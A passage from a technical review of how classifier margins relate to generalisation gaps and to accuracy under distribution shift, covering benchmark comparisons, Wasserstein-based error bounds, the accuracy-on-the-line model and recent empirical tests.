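4. Take the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers and fit a linear formula for the gap.

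They repeated this with 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 324 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table gives the share of the variation in the gap that each version of the formula accounted for, adjusted for its number of inputs.

| Margins used | CIFAR-10, convolutional | CIFAR-10, residual | CIFAR-100, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
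| Best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 0.73 | – | – |

When they fitted the formula on nine tenths of the networks and tested it on the rest, the values in the first row fell only to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. Margins at the input layer alone could be misleading. In one comparison, a network with 85 percent test accuracy had slightly smaller input margins than one with 55 percent, but larger margins at the hidden layers.

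These fits are impressive, but the task was easier than it looks. The formula's 20 weights have to be fitted to networks whose gap is already known. The networks also differed in training accuracy, partly because Jiang and colleagues used heavy regularisation to produce small gaps. A developer choosing among networks that all fit the training data would have less information for predicting the gap.

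### Larger comparisons

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a harder test. They chose three values for each of seven training settings, such as depth, dropout and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped each network at the same training loss so that a measure couldn't succeed merely by reflecting how long the networks had trained. Each measure was a single number with no parameters to fit.

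They scored about 40 measures by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A pair is in the right order if the network with the lower measure has the smaller gap. They also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting.

| Measure | τ, all pairs | Pairs in the right order | τ, only depth varies | τ, only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
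| Inverse output margin | 0.12 | 56% | 0.76 | −0.59 |
| Spectral margin bound | −0.54 | 23% | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 74% | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The output margin, measured at the 10th percentile of the training examples, was barely better than guessing. The small remaining differences in training loss did slightly better, with a τ of 0.15. Fixing the loss may have made the margin a weaker predictor, since both are computed from the same scores and fixing the loss leaves those scores less room to vary.

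The spectral bound correctly separated real labels from random ones in a single architecture, but it ranked different architectures nearly backwards, which is much worse than guessing. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product of norms. Stronger dropout also reduced the gap while increasing the norms.

An average over many settings can also hide failures, so *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) judged each measure by its worst case. The study compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of settings, so none did better than a coin flip in its worst case. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training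 data, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth. A measure can fail this test and still be useful for comparing networks of one design.

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*) ran a contest called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL). Entrants received sets of trained networks with their training data, and had to submit a measure that ranked the networks in each set by generalisation gap. The organisers scored the measures on further sets that the entrants had not seen. The eight tasks contained 550 networks, all trained to nearly zero loss, so ranking by gap was practically the same as ranking by test accuracy. The score was the conditional mutual information between the measure and the gap. A score of 0 means the measure gives no information about which of two networks has the smaller gap once some of their training settings are known,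 and 100 means it determines which one does.

The winners, Natekar and Sharma, got their best result by combining a measure of how tightly each class clusters inside the network with the network's accuracy on blends of training images (*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2020). Neither measure uses margins, but the winners also tried margins at hidden layers on blended images.

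Chuang and colleagues (2021), whose work Mouton and colleagues describe, normalised margins by the k-variance, a different measure of the spread of a network's features. To compute it, one draws two random samples of k examples, pairs each point in one sample with a point in the other to minimise the total distance, and averages the distances over many draws. When the data form several tight clusters that are far apart, the k-variance can be small even though the ordinary variance is large, because most points are paired with a nearby point.

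The table shows the average of the scores that Mouton and colleagues list for each measure, separately for the four tasks that entrants could use for development and the four held-out tasks. The last row is Mouton and colleagues' own measure, which they developed after the contest using only the development tasks.

| Measure | Development tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering and accuracy on blended images | 19.9 | 22.9 |
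| Hidden margins on blended images | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Hidden margins divided by k-variance | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| Constrained input margins | 29.3 | 27.0 |

The hidden-margin measures lost more than half their score on the new tasks. The clustering measure did slightly better on the same tasks, so they weren't simply harder. The averages are rough because each group has only four tasks, but a good result for hidden margins on one collection of networks is weak evidence about another.

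### Directions in which the data vary

Plain input margins had been even worse predictors of test accuracy than hidden margins. Mouton and colleagues ranked the PGDL networks by average input margin and compared that ranking with test accuracy. Kendall's τ averaged 0.24 over the eight tasks, ranging from −0.14 on photographs of flowers to 0.68 on house numbers.

Their explanation is that the nearest boundary may lie in a direction in which the data don't vary. In MNIST, for example, the pixels at the border of the image are black in every training example. A network has a small input margin if brightening these pixels slightly changes its answer, but this causes no errors on new digits from the same distribution because their border pixels are black too.

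Mouton and colleagues therefore allowed changes only along the top principal components of the training data. The first principal component is the direction in which the inputs vary most, the next is the direction of most remaining variation perpendicular to it, and so on. If the rows of a matrix P are these directions, the first-order margin becomes

|g(x)| / ‖P∇g(x)‖.

They kept between three and eight directions per dataset. For CIFAR-10 it was five, out of 3,072 pixel values.

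Suppose two networks both have a score difference of 1.5 on an image. The first network's gradient has length 0.3 within the chosen directions and 5 outside them, and the second's has lengths 0.6 and 3. The second network has the larger plain margin, about 0.49 compared with 0.30, but the first has the larger constrained margin, 5 compared with 2.5.

Constraining the margins and repeating the estimate in small steps raised the average τ from 0.24 to 0.66. On the first task, which used CIFAR-10 networks, τ rose from 0.03 to 0.80. Hidden margins reached an average of 0.51 at the first layer and 0.42 when averaged over all layers. When Mouton and colleagues used later principal components, in which the data vary less, the margins became less predictive, and on the CIFAR-10 task the correlation turned negative.

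On one task, constrained margins did worse than plain input margins, with a τ of only 0.23 compared with 0.36. Depth was a problem here too, because on the CIFAR-10 task the relationship between margin and accuracy was different for networks with two convolutional layers than for networks with six. Still, no network had both a large constrained margin and low accuracy, so a large margin may always help even if it doesn't fully determine performance.

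The training images determine which directions count, so the choice of directions relies on the new data resembling the old. A boundary in an ignored direction is harmless only as long as new images don't vary along that direction either.

### Training for larger margins

A correlation between margins and accuracy doesn't tell us whether enlarging a network's margins would improve it. Elsayed and colleagues tried this directly. For each training example and each chosen layer, their loss adds a penalty of

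max(0, γ − d),

where d is the signed first-order margin at that layer and γ is the margin they want. An example that has enough room costs nothing, and one that is too close to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, costs more the further it has to move.

Training with this loss hardly changed accuracy when the networks had the full training set and correct labels. On MNIST, networks trained with this loss and networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, both scored 99.4 percent. Both scored about 90 percent on CIFAR-10 and 78 percent on ImageNet, where there was much more room for improvement. Mouton and colleagues summarise that the margin increased measurably but test accuracy did not improve significantly.

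The larger margins did protect against small input changes designed to cause errors. Under one such attack on ImageNet, accuracy was 44 percent with the margin loss and 33 percent with cross-entropy. On MNIST, when the attacker designed the changes using a different network, accuracy was 90 percent with the margin loss and 67 percent with cross-entropy. Such gains are expected if the input margins really grew.

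The margin loss also gave higher accuracy on unaltered images when the training data were noisy or scarce. With 80 percent of the MNIST training labels subject to random corruption, it reached 96.4 percent accuracy, compared with 93.9 percent for cross-entropy. With only 68 training images, one version of the margin loss beat cross-entropy by about 3.7 percentage points. A margin penalty may matter more when the training examples don't determine where the boundary should be. But the margin loss also changes how strongly mislabelled examples affect training, so larger margins may not be the reason for the gain with corrupted labels.

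If larger margins in general caused higher accuracy on familiar data, Elsayed and colleagues should have seen a gain with the full training sets too. The lack of one could mean that margins are only a symptom of whatever makes a network generalise, but Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues warn against drawing such conclusions from this kind of experiment. The penalty can make training harder, and ordinary training may already favour the property in question, in which case the penalty changes little. The second reason is less convincing here because the margins did grow, although they may have grown mainly in directions that real images don't use. Increasing constrained margins during training would better test whether they cause good generalisation.

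A symptom can still be a good predictor, as Dziugaite and colleagues show with an example. One bound on the error of a support vector machine is proportional to ‖w‖/n. It can be informative for weights that come straight from training, because 1/‖w‖ is then the smallest training margin. But doubling w after training doubles the bound without changing the classifier's answers, so the length of w is informative only because of how training sets it. If a network's margin is informative for a similar reason, a developer can use it to compare networks trained in the same way, but it may stop being informative once training optimizes the margin directly.

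### Measures that change when accuracy does not

A useful measure should also stay roughly constant when a change in training does not affect accuracy. Zhang and Louis (2025, revised 2026) tested this in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* by making small changes to the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the learning rate (the size of its steps).

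They looked closely at the path norm, the best of the norms in the 2019 comparison. Squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of all ones and adding up the output scores gives the sum of the squared products of weights along every path from input to output. The measure is the square root of this sum divided by the number of training examples. Dividing by the output margin gives a margin-normalised version.

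Zhang and Louis trained a 50-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using 100 to 50,000 training images. They compared two common optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and Adam. With SGD, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm was around 0.1 and did not change in a consistent direction. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. The test error changed little between the three set-ups. In a related experiment, they corrupted more and more of the labels, and a tenfold change in learning rate reversed the direction of the path norm's trend.

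The measures also kept changing after the network had fit all its training data. With SGD, the network reached 100 percent training accuracy after about 27 epochs, or passes through the data, and both the path norm and its ratio to the margin then drifted downwards. With Adam, it took about 114 epochs, and both kept rising afterwards. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam inflates the scores more than SGD does once the network classifies every training example correctly. Test error stayed at a similar level, so the rising measures were not a sign of overfitting.

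To compare measures, they took pairs of runs with test errors within one percentage point of each other and computed the typical factor by which each measure differed between them. The factor was about 1.2 for the inverse output margin, about 2.6 for the path norm divided by the margin, and about 10²⁸ for the product of spectral norms divided by the margin. Depth explains much of the last figure, since a threefold difference in each of 50 layers multiplies to nearly 10²⁴.

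The norms therefore cause most of the instability. Zhang and Louis found that, with both optimisers, the inverse output margin fell early in training and then stayed near its lowest level. But on CIFAR-10 with Adam at the higher learning rate, it stopped falling for a while as the training set grew, even though accuracy kept improving.

Dividing the output margin by a norm of the weights is supposed to remove the effect of scale, but in many modern networks it makes the result depend on scale. A normalisation layer rescales the activations it receives to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before it leaves every score, and therefore the output margin, unchanged. The norm doubles, so the normalised margin halves. Zhang and Louis used this property in a network whose answers don't depend on the scale of its trained weights. They proved that a particular schedule of growing learning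 rates produces exactly the same classifier at every step as ordinary training, only with larger weights. In their experiments, the path norm, with or without the margin, rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed.

Their audit covered output margins and norms, but neither the hidden-layer distributions of the 2018 study nor constrained input margins, which avoid this problem because they use no norm of the weights. Zhang and Louis also stress that stability alone doesn't make a measure useful. The number of parameters was perfectly stable in their tests, yet networks with more parameters tended to have smaller gaps in the 2019 comparison, the opposite of what a complexity measure should predict. The output margin was among the steadier measures in the audit, but it ranked only 56 percent of pairs correctly in the 2019 comparison.

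## How a margin could protect accuracy when the data shift

The classical margin bounds cover only new examples from the training distribution P. To extend the argument to a different distribution Q, we need an assumption about how Q differs from P. The simplest is that Q consists of examples from P, each moved a short distance. If a classifier's boundary is farther from the original examples, they can move farther without crossing it.

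### A limit on every example's movement

Suppose the shift moves each input by at most δ and leaves its label alone. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the output margin, so that moving an input by δ changes its margin by at most Lδ. An example that starts with margin m still has a margin of at least m − Lδ after the move. The classifier can get it wrong only if m was at most Lδ, so

OOD error ≤ share of ID examples with a margin of Lδ or less.

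For geometric and input margins, L is 1 because moving a point by δ can't change its distance to the boundary by more than δ. Suppose two classifiers each get 2 percent of validation examples wrong. The first has another 3 percent that it classifies correctly but that lie within 0.5 of its boundary, and the second has another 20 percent. If no example moves more than 0.5, the first classifier's error is at most 5 percent, while the second's could reach 22 percent. A developer can estimate these shares from validation data, though only roughly for a deep network.

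*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proves this bound for linear classifiers and describes the margin as a buffer. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because every example within δ of the boundary might move straight to it. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard adversarial tests, in which an attacker makes a small change to each input to cause an error, also limit how far each example can move.

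When a large shift happens gradually, Kumar and colleagues restore the margin by retraining the classifier after each small step on its own labels for the new data, most of which are still correct. They tried this on yearbook portraits labelled by gender. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 scored 98 percent on held-out photographs from those years and 75 percent on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Retraining directly on the latest photographs raised the accuracy on them to 77 percent, and retraining through the intermediate years raised it to 84 percent. Regularisation maintains the margin, and without it the gradual method also reached only 77 percent. This fits the margin account, but it could also be because an unregularised classifier can fit its own labels perfectly without moving its boundary at all.

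### A limit on the average distance

A limit on every example is strict, because a single photograph that changes completely makes δ large. We can limit the average distance instead. We match all of P with all of Q, pairing only examples that have the same label, and average the distances within pairs. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average that any such matching gives. For instance, if P has points at 0 and 10 and Q has points at 1 and 11, all with the same label, matching 0 with 1 and 10 with 11 gives an average of 1. The other matching gives 10, so W is 1.

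Now choose any positive γ. If the classifier gets an OOD example wrong, there are two possibilities. Its ID partner may have had a margin of γ or less. Otherwise the move used up a margin of more than γ, which takes a distance of at least γ/L. By Markov's inequality, at most a share LW/γ of the examples can have moved that far, or the average would exceed W. Therefore

OOD error ≤ P(ID margin ≤ γ) + L·W/γ.

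With L = 1, W = 0.05 and 4 percent of examples at margins of 1 or less, setting γ = 1 limits the error to 4 + 5 = 9 percent. The bound holds for every γ, so we can use the γ that gives the lowest limit. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) derive a bound with a similar term.

Doubling all the scores doubles both L and the margins, so the best available bound stays the same. A lower L helps only if the margins don't shrink in proportion. Limiting L during training can also make it harder to fit the data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports this trade-off for a related bound and predicts that the bound will be U-shaped as L varies.

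### The worst shift of a given size

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use an exact formula for the highest error that any shift with Wasserstein distance W or less can cause. It is the smallest value, over all positive γ, of

average of max(0, 1 − d/γ) + W/γ,

where d is an ID example's distance to the boundary, or zero if the classifier already gets it wrong. This is never higher than the previous bound with L = 1, because an example with a distance between 0 and γ counts only in part.

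The worst shift moves the correctly classified examples nearest to the boundary first, each just far enough to cause a mistake, until the total movement reaches the limit set by W. For example, suppose a classifier gets 20 of 1,000 examples wrong, 50 of the correctly classified examples are 0.2 from the boundary, and the rest are further away. If W is 0.005, the examples can move a total of 5 (1,000 × 0.005), which is enough to bring 25 of the 50 to the boundary. The error then rises from 2 to 4.5 percent.

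For very small shifts, only the smallest margin matters. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is then a max-margin classifier: among the classifiers that make the fewest mistakes, it has the largest minimum margin on the examples it gets right. But with 10,000 equally weighted examples, this result requires W to be less than a ten-thousandth of that margin, so the total movement is too small to bring even one whole example to the boundary.

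For larger shifts, the worst-case error depends on the lower part of the margin distribution. The error stays at or below a fraction ρ exactly when the fraction ρ of examples nearest the boundary are at an average distance of at least W/ρ from it. For example, to keep the error to 10 percent when W is 0.05, the nearest tenth of the examples must be at least 0.5 from the boundary on average. This is a reason to summarise many small margins rather than use only the smallest one, which the boosting experiments also supported.

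Average margins can be misleading. Suppose that after a shift, one classifier gets every example right with an output margin of 0.01, while another gets 90 percent wrong by 0.001 and the rest right by 1. The second classifier's average margin is about 0.1, ten times the first's. Le and colleagues prove that ranking classifiers by the worst-case value of a margin-based loss, or of cross-entropy, can be just as misleading. They also found pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and worst-case error ranked in opposite orders.

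### Gaussian margins and the accuracy line

These bounds limit the error but don't predict it. A prediction requires knowing how the margins are distributed and how the shift changes them. Suppose a classifier's ID margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its accuracy is the probability of a positive margin, which is

Φ(μ/σ).

On the probit scale, accuracy is simply μ/σ.

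Miller and colleagues use this to derive the accuracy line. They take two equally common classes whose inputs form Gaussian clouds centred at c and −c, with noise of standard deviation s in every direction. For a linear classifier with weights w and no offset, the margins have mean w·c/‖w‖ and standard deviation s. The shift multiplies the centres by r and the noise by k, and also moves the centres by β in a random direction Δ of length 1, with opposite signs for the two classes. Substituting the new mean and standard deviation gives

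Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (r/k)·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + β(w·Δ)/(k·s·‖w‖).

If the last term is small, all the classifiers lie near one line with slope r/k. This term is usually small when there are many features, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any weights chosen independently of it.

Miller and colleagues simulated data with 100,000 features, r = 0.7, k = 1, β = 0.5 and s about 0.032. With these values, the last term is below 0.14 with 95 percent probability for any one classifier. An ID accuracy of 97.7 percent has a probit of 2, so the line predicts a probit of 1.4, or 91.9 percent OOD accuracy. Allowing for a difference of 0.14 either way in the probit gives a range from 89.7 to 93.8 percent. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation.

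This derivation shows how a line can arise, but it doesn't fully explain the lines on real data. It always gives a line through the point where both accuracies are 50 percent, but the line for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 passes below that point. The good fit on the probit scale also isn't strong evidence for Gaussian margins, because Mania and Sra found that two straight segments in raw accuracy fit the ImageNet models equally well.

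When the derivation does apply, margins don't help predict OOD accuracy once we know validation accuracy. Every classifier's mean margin shrinks by the same factor r and every spread changes by the same factor k, so OOD accuracy is determined by μ/σ, which we can already get from validation accuracy. The average margin would still correlate almost perfectly with OOD accuracy, but only because s is the same for all the classifiers, so a larger μ means higher ID accuracy.

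### When margins add information

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, have Gaussian margins. A's margins have a mean (μ) of 2 and a standard deviation (σ) of 1, while B's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have μ/σ = 2, so both are 97.7 percent accurate on familiar data. The table gives their accuracy after several shifts.

| Shift | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
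| Mean margins halve, spreads stay the same | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Every point moves 0.5 towards the boundary | 93.3% | 84.1% |
| Every direction gains independent noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| Points move 2 along A's direction and 0.5 along B's | 50.0% | 84.1% |

Halving the mean margins is a rescaling of the kind Miller and colleagues assume, and it keeps the two classifiers equal. A fixed movement does not. If every point moves a distance t towards the boundary, the probit of the new accuracy is

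(μ − t)/σ = μ/σ − t/σ.

Validation accuracy determines μ/σ but not t/σ. Among classifiers with equal validation accuracy, the one with larger and more widely spread margins loses less.

The order reverses in the last row. A classifier's direction here is the direction of its weights, which is the shortest way to its boundary. If A's and B's directions are perpendicular, a shift of about 2.06 units can move a point 2 units towards A's boundary and only 0.5 towards B's. A's larger margin does not protect its accuracy when the shift moves points mainly along A's direction.

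Margins can also be more informative than validation accuracy when the shift adds the same noise to every feature. Miller and colleagues simulated this with 500 features, ten of which had a tenth as much noise as the rest. If the class centres differ equally in every feature, the classifier with the best possible ID accuracy, 99.3 percent, relies heavily on the ten less noisy features. A classifier that weights all features equally has an ID accuracy of 92.3 percent, but its mean margin is 1, compared with 0.21 for the more accurate classifier.

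The simulated shift adds noise with half the standard deviation of the ordinary features. This makes the quiet features five times as noisy but hardly affects the others. The first classifier's accuracy falls to 72 percent and the second's to 90, so the margins rank them correctly and validation accuracy doesn't. The logistic and ridge regression models that did well on the shifted data were likewise those trained with a stronger penalty on ‖w‖².

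### Assumptions

These examples show what has to be true for a larger margin to give better accuracy on shifted data:

- The shift preserves labels. If it turns an example of one class into an example of another, a correct classifier should change its answer, and a large margin makes that less likely. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) handles a changing labelling rule by adding a separate term to the bound. The matching of examples by label also requires the class frequencies to stay the same, which they don't in the flu example.
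- The shift is small relative to the margins. If every point moves 3 units towards the boundary, A's accuracy falls to 16 percent and B's to almost zero, so neither is any use.
- The distance is measured in a space where it reflects how much the data really change.
- The shift has no special alignment with one classifier's direction.

The choice of space matters because the same shift can be large in one set of units and small in another. In the example with 500 features, suppose we divide each feature by its noise level and adjust the weights to match. Each classifier gives the same answers as before, but the mean margins are now 2.44 and 1.43, so the ranking by margin reverses. In these units, a mean margin is the probit of validation accuracy. The original units give the right ranking because the added noise is equal in all directions in those units.

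Pixel space is often a poor choice for measuring these distances. Lowering all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale makes the picture only a little darker, but moves it a Euclidean distance of 5.54. If a classifier's boundary is 0.23 away from the original image, the displacement bound can't guarantee that the classifier gets the darker one right, even if it does.

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, measure distance in a feature space instead. They assume that in some feature space the classes are separated, and every new example is much closer to a familiar one than the classes are to each other. They also assume that nearby examples have the same best label. Nearest-neighbour classification can then work on the new data, even if the old and new inputs never overlap in their original form.

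That space is hard to find. In one of their examples, two features separate the familiar classes equally well, but only one brings the new data close to the old. The developer can use unlabelled new data to tell which feature to use. In another example, unlabelled data aren't enough, and the developer needs some labels.

The direction of a shift can matter more than its size. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) considers random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel value. It calculates that if a linear classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy copies of an image wrong, its boundary is only about 0.23 from the clean image. With about 3,000 pixel values, the noise moves the image by 5.54, more than 20 times as far. Only movement towards the boundary can cause an error, and that movement is typically about 0.1. A bound that uses the full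 distance is therefore far too pessimistic for random noise.

A small shift aligned against a classifier's weights can affect its accuracy more than a much larger random shift. In the simulation with 100,000 features, a random Δ of length 1 typically changes a classifier's OOD probit by about 0.05. Miller and colleagues also tried a Δ of length 0.03 pointing directly against one classifier's weights, which lowers that classifier's probit by 0.47. If the line predicts 91.9 percent accuracy, the classifier then reaches only 82.3 percent. A real shift can be aligned this way by accident, since the classifier may rely on a feature that stops working or reverses in the new data.

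Kumar and colleagues describe a case with two features, where a positive example lies at (1, 1) and a negative one at (−1, −1). One classifier uses only the first feature and another uses only the second. Both label the two examples correctly with a margin of 1. The second feature then drifts until the examples are at (1, −1/3) and (−1, 1/3). The first classifier still labels both correctly, but the second now gets both wrong.

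The max-margin classifier weights both features equally and has a margin of 1.41. The drift moved each example only 1.33, less than the margin, so this classifier still gets every example right. If the drift continues to (1, −2) and (−1, 2), the max-margin classifier gets everything wrong too, while the classifier that uses only the first feature still gets everything right. Before the drift, that classifier had the same validation accuracy as the max-margin classifier and a smaller margin.

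### Comparison with classical domain-adaptation bounds

Domain-adaptation theory studies how to train on one distribution for use on another. Its classical bounds also limit the error on Q by the error on P plus a measure of how different the two distributions are. A simple version is

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d(P, Q),

where d can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If no night photograph is identical to a daytime one, this distance is 1 and the bound is useless. The Wasserstein distance can still be small, provided the night photographs lie close to daytime ones in the chosen space.

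Ben-David and others (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, count only the differences that a given set of classifiers can detect. Their bound has the form

OOD error ≤ ID error + D + λ.

D is the largest change, from P to Q, in how often any two classifiers in the set disagree. λ is the smallest total error on P and Q that a single classifier in the set can achieve, so it is small only if some classifier does well on both. Neither term depends on the classifier we want to evaluate, so the bound gives the same limit to any two classifiers in the set with equal ID error and can't help us choose between them. The margin bounds give A and B different limits.

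Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, note that the classical bounds are usually too loose to guarantee anything in practice. They replace D with a quantity specific to one classifier, which they estimate by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on ID data and disagree with it on unlabelled OOD data. If the two disagree on 2 percent of daytime photographs and 20 percent of night ones, the limit on the night error is the daytime error plus 18 points, with a small allowance for sampling. The bound assumes that the classifier's disagreement with the true labels rises no more from day to night than its disagreement with the critic. It held in almost all of their experiments, but computing it requires photographs taken at night.

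Other classical bounds use the Wasserstein distance and are closely related to the margin bound. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the average loss changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance if the classifier and the loss are both Lipschitz. The error count isn't Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. A loss that is 1 for margins of zero or less and falls linearly to 0 at margin γ avoids this jump. Its average is at least the error rate and at most the share of examples with a margin of γ or less. Moving an example by one unit changes this loss by at most L/γ, so a shift of average distance W raises its average by at most LW/γ, which gives the margin bound again.

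Miller and colleagues object that the classical bounds don't explain the accuracy line. Those bounds make OOD accuracy predictable only when they force it to be close to ID accuracy, but on the line OOD accuracy is predictable even though it is much lower than ID accuracy. The same objection applies to the margin bounds, which limit each classifier's error but don't determine which classifier will do better. In the last row of the table for A and B, each point moves by about 2.06. At that distance, B's actual error is 16 percent and A's is 50 percent, even though the displacement bound allows B an error of up to 98 percent and A only 52 percent.

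## Tests of margins and related measures on shifted data

Three studies from 2026 tested whether measurements on ID data predict how well networks do on other data. One tried to predict the generalisation gap on shifted images, another performance on shifted images, and the third accuracy on classes absent from training. They used output margins, or measured how widely the classes spread inside the network or in its outputs. None measured the distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is the margin in the displacement bounds, so they test the margin argument only indirectly.

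### Inverse margins and the generalisation gap

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, extended the 2019 comparison of complexity measures to shifted data. They trained networks in more than 10,000 configurations and computed over 40 measures from the networks and their training data. On CIFAR-10, they used three convolutional designs and varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. They took the shifted images from CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur, and CIFAR-10-P, a related set of perturbed images. For natural shifts, they trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on three of the four image styles in PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested it on the fourth. They did the same with the four photo collections in VLCS.

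Each measure was used to predict the generalisation gap on ID or shifted test images. The simplest margin measure was the inverse margin, one divided by the 10th percentile of the output margins on the training set. The theory that larger margins go with smaller gaps predicts a positive Kendall's τ between the inverse margin and the gap. A negative τ would mean that networks with larger margins tended to have larger gaps.

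On CIFAR-10, many measures in the norm and margin family had a negative τ for both the ID gap and the shifted gap. This is weak evidence against margins, because the family consists mostly of weight norms. Only four of its eleven measures contain a margin, and three of those divide a weight norm by the margin. Norms had already done badly in the same-distribution tests.

For PACS and VLCS, the table gives τ between the inverse margin and the gap, averaged over the four choices of unseen style or collection.

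| Measure | PACS, ID | PACS, shifted | VLCS, ID | VLCS, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse margin | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Weight norm divided by margin | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | −0.55 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The inverse margin has the predicted sign in all four columns, but a τ of 0.06 means it ordered only 53 percent of pairs correctly. Each unseen style or collection had just twelve runs, and these differed only in learning rate and weight decay. For a measure unrelated to the gap, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 on twelve runs, or 0.11 after averaging four independent sets, so none of the margin values in the table is clearly different from zero.

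For CIFAR-10, Nakai and colleagues also computed the conditional mutual information between each measure and the gap, the kind of score used in the PGDL contest. On the contest's scale from 0 to 100, the inverse margin scored 0.3 for the ID gap, 4.1 for CIFAR-10-C and 4.0 for CIFAR-10-P. It scored highest in its family on both shifted sets, and only one measure from any family scored higher on CIFAR-10-C, at 4.6. So the output margin carried some information about the shifted gap beyond what the training settings gave. But 4 out of 100 is very little, and this score doesn't show whether the relationship has the predicted sign.

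Two details of the set-up make these results harder to interpret. First, the inverse margin keeps its sign, so a network that misclassifies more than a tenth of its training images gets a negative value. Margins of 5, 0.1 and −0.1 become 0.2, 10 and −10, so the network with the worst margin gets the lowest score, which should indicate the smallest gap. Second, the versions that divide a norm by the margin ignore the margin's sign, so margins of 5 and −5 count as equally good.

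A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy. A network with 100 percent training accuracy and 70 percent accuracy on shifted images has a gap of 30 points. One with 80 and 60 percent has a gap of only 20 points but is the worse choice. The 2019 comparison limited this problem by stopping every network at the same training loss. Nakai and colleagues instead trained all their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs, so their results don't directly show whether margins rank networks by OOD accuracy.

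The sign of a correlation can also depend on which hyperparameter differs between the networks. In a small test on a language model, the inverse margin had a τ of 0.45 with the ID gap when only the learning rate varied and −0.73 when only the batch size varied. Sharpness measures, which include the curvature in the table, mostly correlated positively with the gap on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but negatively on PACS and VLCS. Nakai and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain this reversal. A developer who learned from the CIFAR-10 results to prefer flat minima would have chosen the wrong networks on the other two datasets.

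### Comparing the spread between and within classes

Mahbub and Biswas did predict performance on shifted data, using a score called STAMP that compares how much a network's outputs vary between classes with how much they vary within them. The score uses two kinds of image pairs from the ID data. Related pairs show the same class or the same patient, and random pairs show different ones. If V_related and V_random are the average squared distances between the output probabilities for the two kinds of pair, then

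STAMP = 1 − V_related / V_random.

For example, if related pairs are 0.2 apart on average and random pairs are 1.0 apart, the score is 0.8. The score is 1 if the network gives the same output for both images in every related pair, and 0 if its outputs differ as much within related pairs as between random images. If the images in each related pair are drawn independently from the same class, the score estimates the share of the variation in outputs that is due to differences between classes.

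The medical test used 44 networks that assess chest X-rays for 14 conditions. Most of the networks were trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The related pairs were successive X-rays of the same patient, whatever their labels. The target was AUC, averaged over the conditions, on three sets of X-rays from other sources and on RSNA, a set of NIH images with new pneumonia labels. The table shows the rank correlation with that target for both STAMP and ordinary AUC on labelled NIH images.

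| Test set | STAMP | AUC on NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA, pneumonia only | 0.311 | 0.291 |

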